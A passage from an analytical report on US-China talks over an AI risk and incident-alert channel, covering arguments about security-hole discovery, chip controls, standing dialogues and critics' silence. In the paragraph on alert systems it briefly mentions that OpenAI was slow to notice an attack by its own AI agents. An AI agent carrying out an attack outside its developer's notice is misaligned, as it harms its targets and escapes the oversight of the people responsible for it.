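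Mast argued that even a small lead matters. If an American model finds security holes six days before a Chinese one does, he said, Americans have six days to repair them, but if China is six days ahead, it can use them to attack. This is an argument against delaying American models, which the talks do not do. It could also support the incident channel, because a warning six days before an attack would give Americans time to repair their systems.

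The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, worried before the September summit that Beijing would try to draw the United States closer to its position on Taiwan. It noted that a White House review was holding up a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion, and expected China to seek further delay. A hawk could similarly worry that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for something more valuable. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The administration did not grant this request, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

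Sanders had welcomed the plan for talks in July, but in September he was still asking for a treaty, which the talks had not brought any closer.

Researchers who work on AI risk mostly approved of the talks and wanted them to last. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing arrangement with regular meetings and a narrow scope in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. One of their models is a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss dangerous encounters at sea. But China suspended those meetings in 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two governments to talk regularly before they face an emergency, as they write in *Before the first AI crisis*. Samm Sacks of New America expected limited results but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations would be an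 important starting point.

On 23 September, Dario Amodei had proposed to the UN Security Council beginning with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify them, and then building a global alert system. Washington and Beijing started with the alerts instead, probably because these require no verification and restrict nobody. An alert system is limited, however, because a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack.

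### Whether critics accused the administration of helping China

None of the prominent critics of Sanders's panel appears to have accused Bessent of helping China by negotiating with it. Democrats who criticised the administration over China and AI usually focused on its chip exports. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, for example, raised these at the September hearing on foreign influence.

The critics attacked the April panel before it began but kept quiet about the government talks. Party loyalty and the view that only the government should deal with an adversary are more likely explanations for this difference than how little the talks required of American companies. The limited requirements may have contributed to the silence, since someone can oppose a ban on superintelligence without opposing a telephone line, but the panel required even less because it could not commit the United States to anything.

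On 14 September, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, implying that China's approval discredited it. By that reasoning, Xi's open support for the dialogue that Trump's government announced eleven days later would also count against the dialogue.
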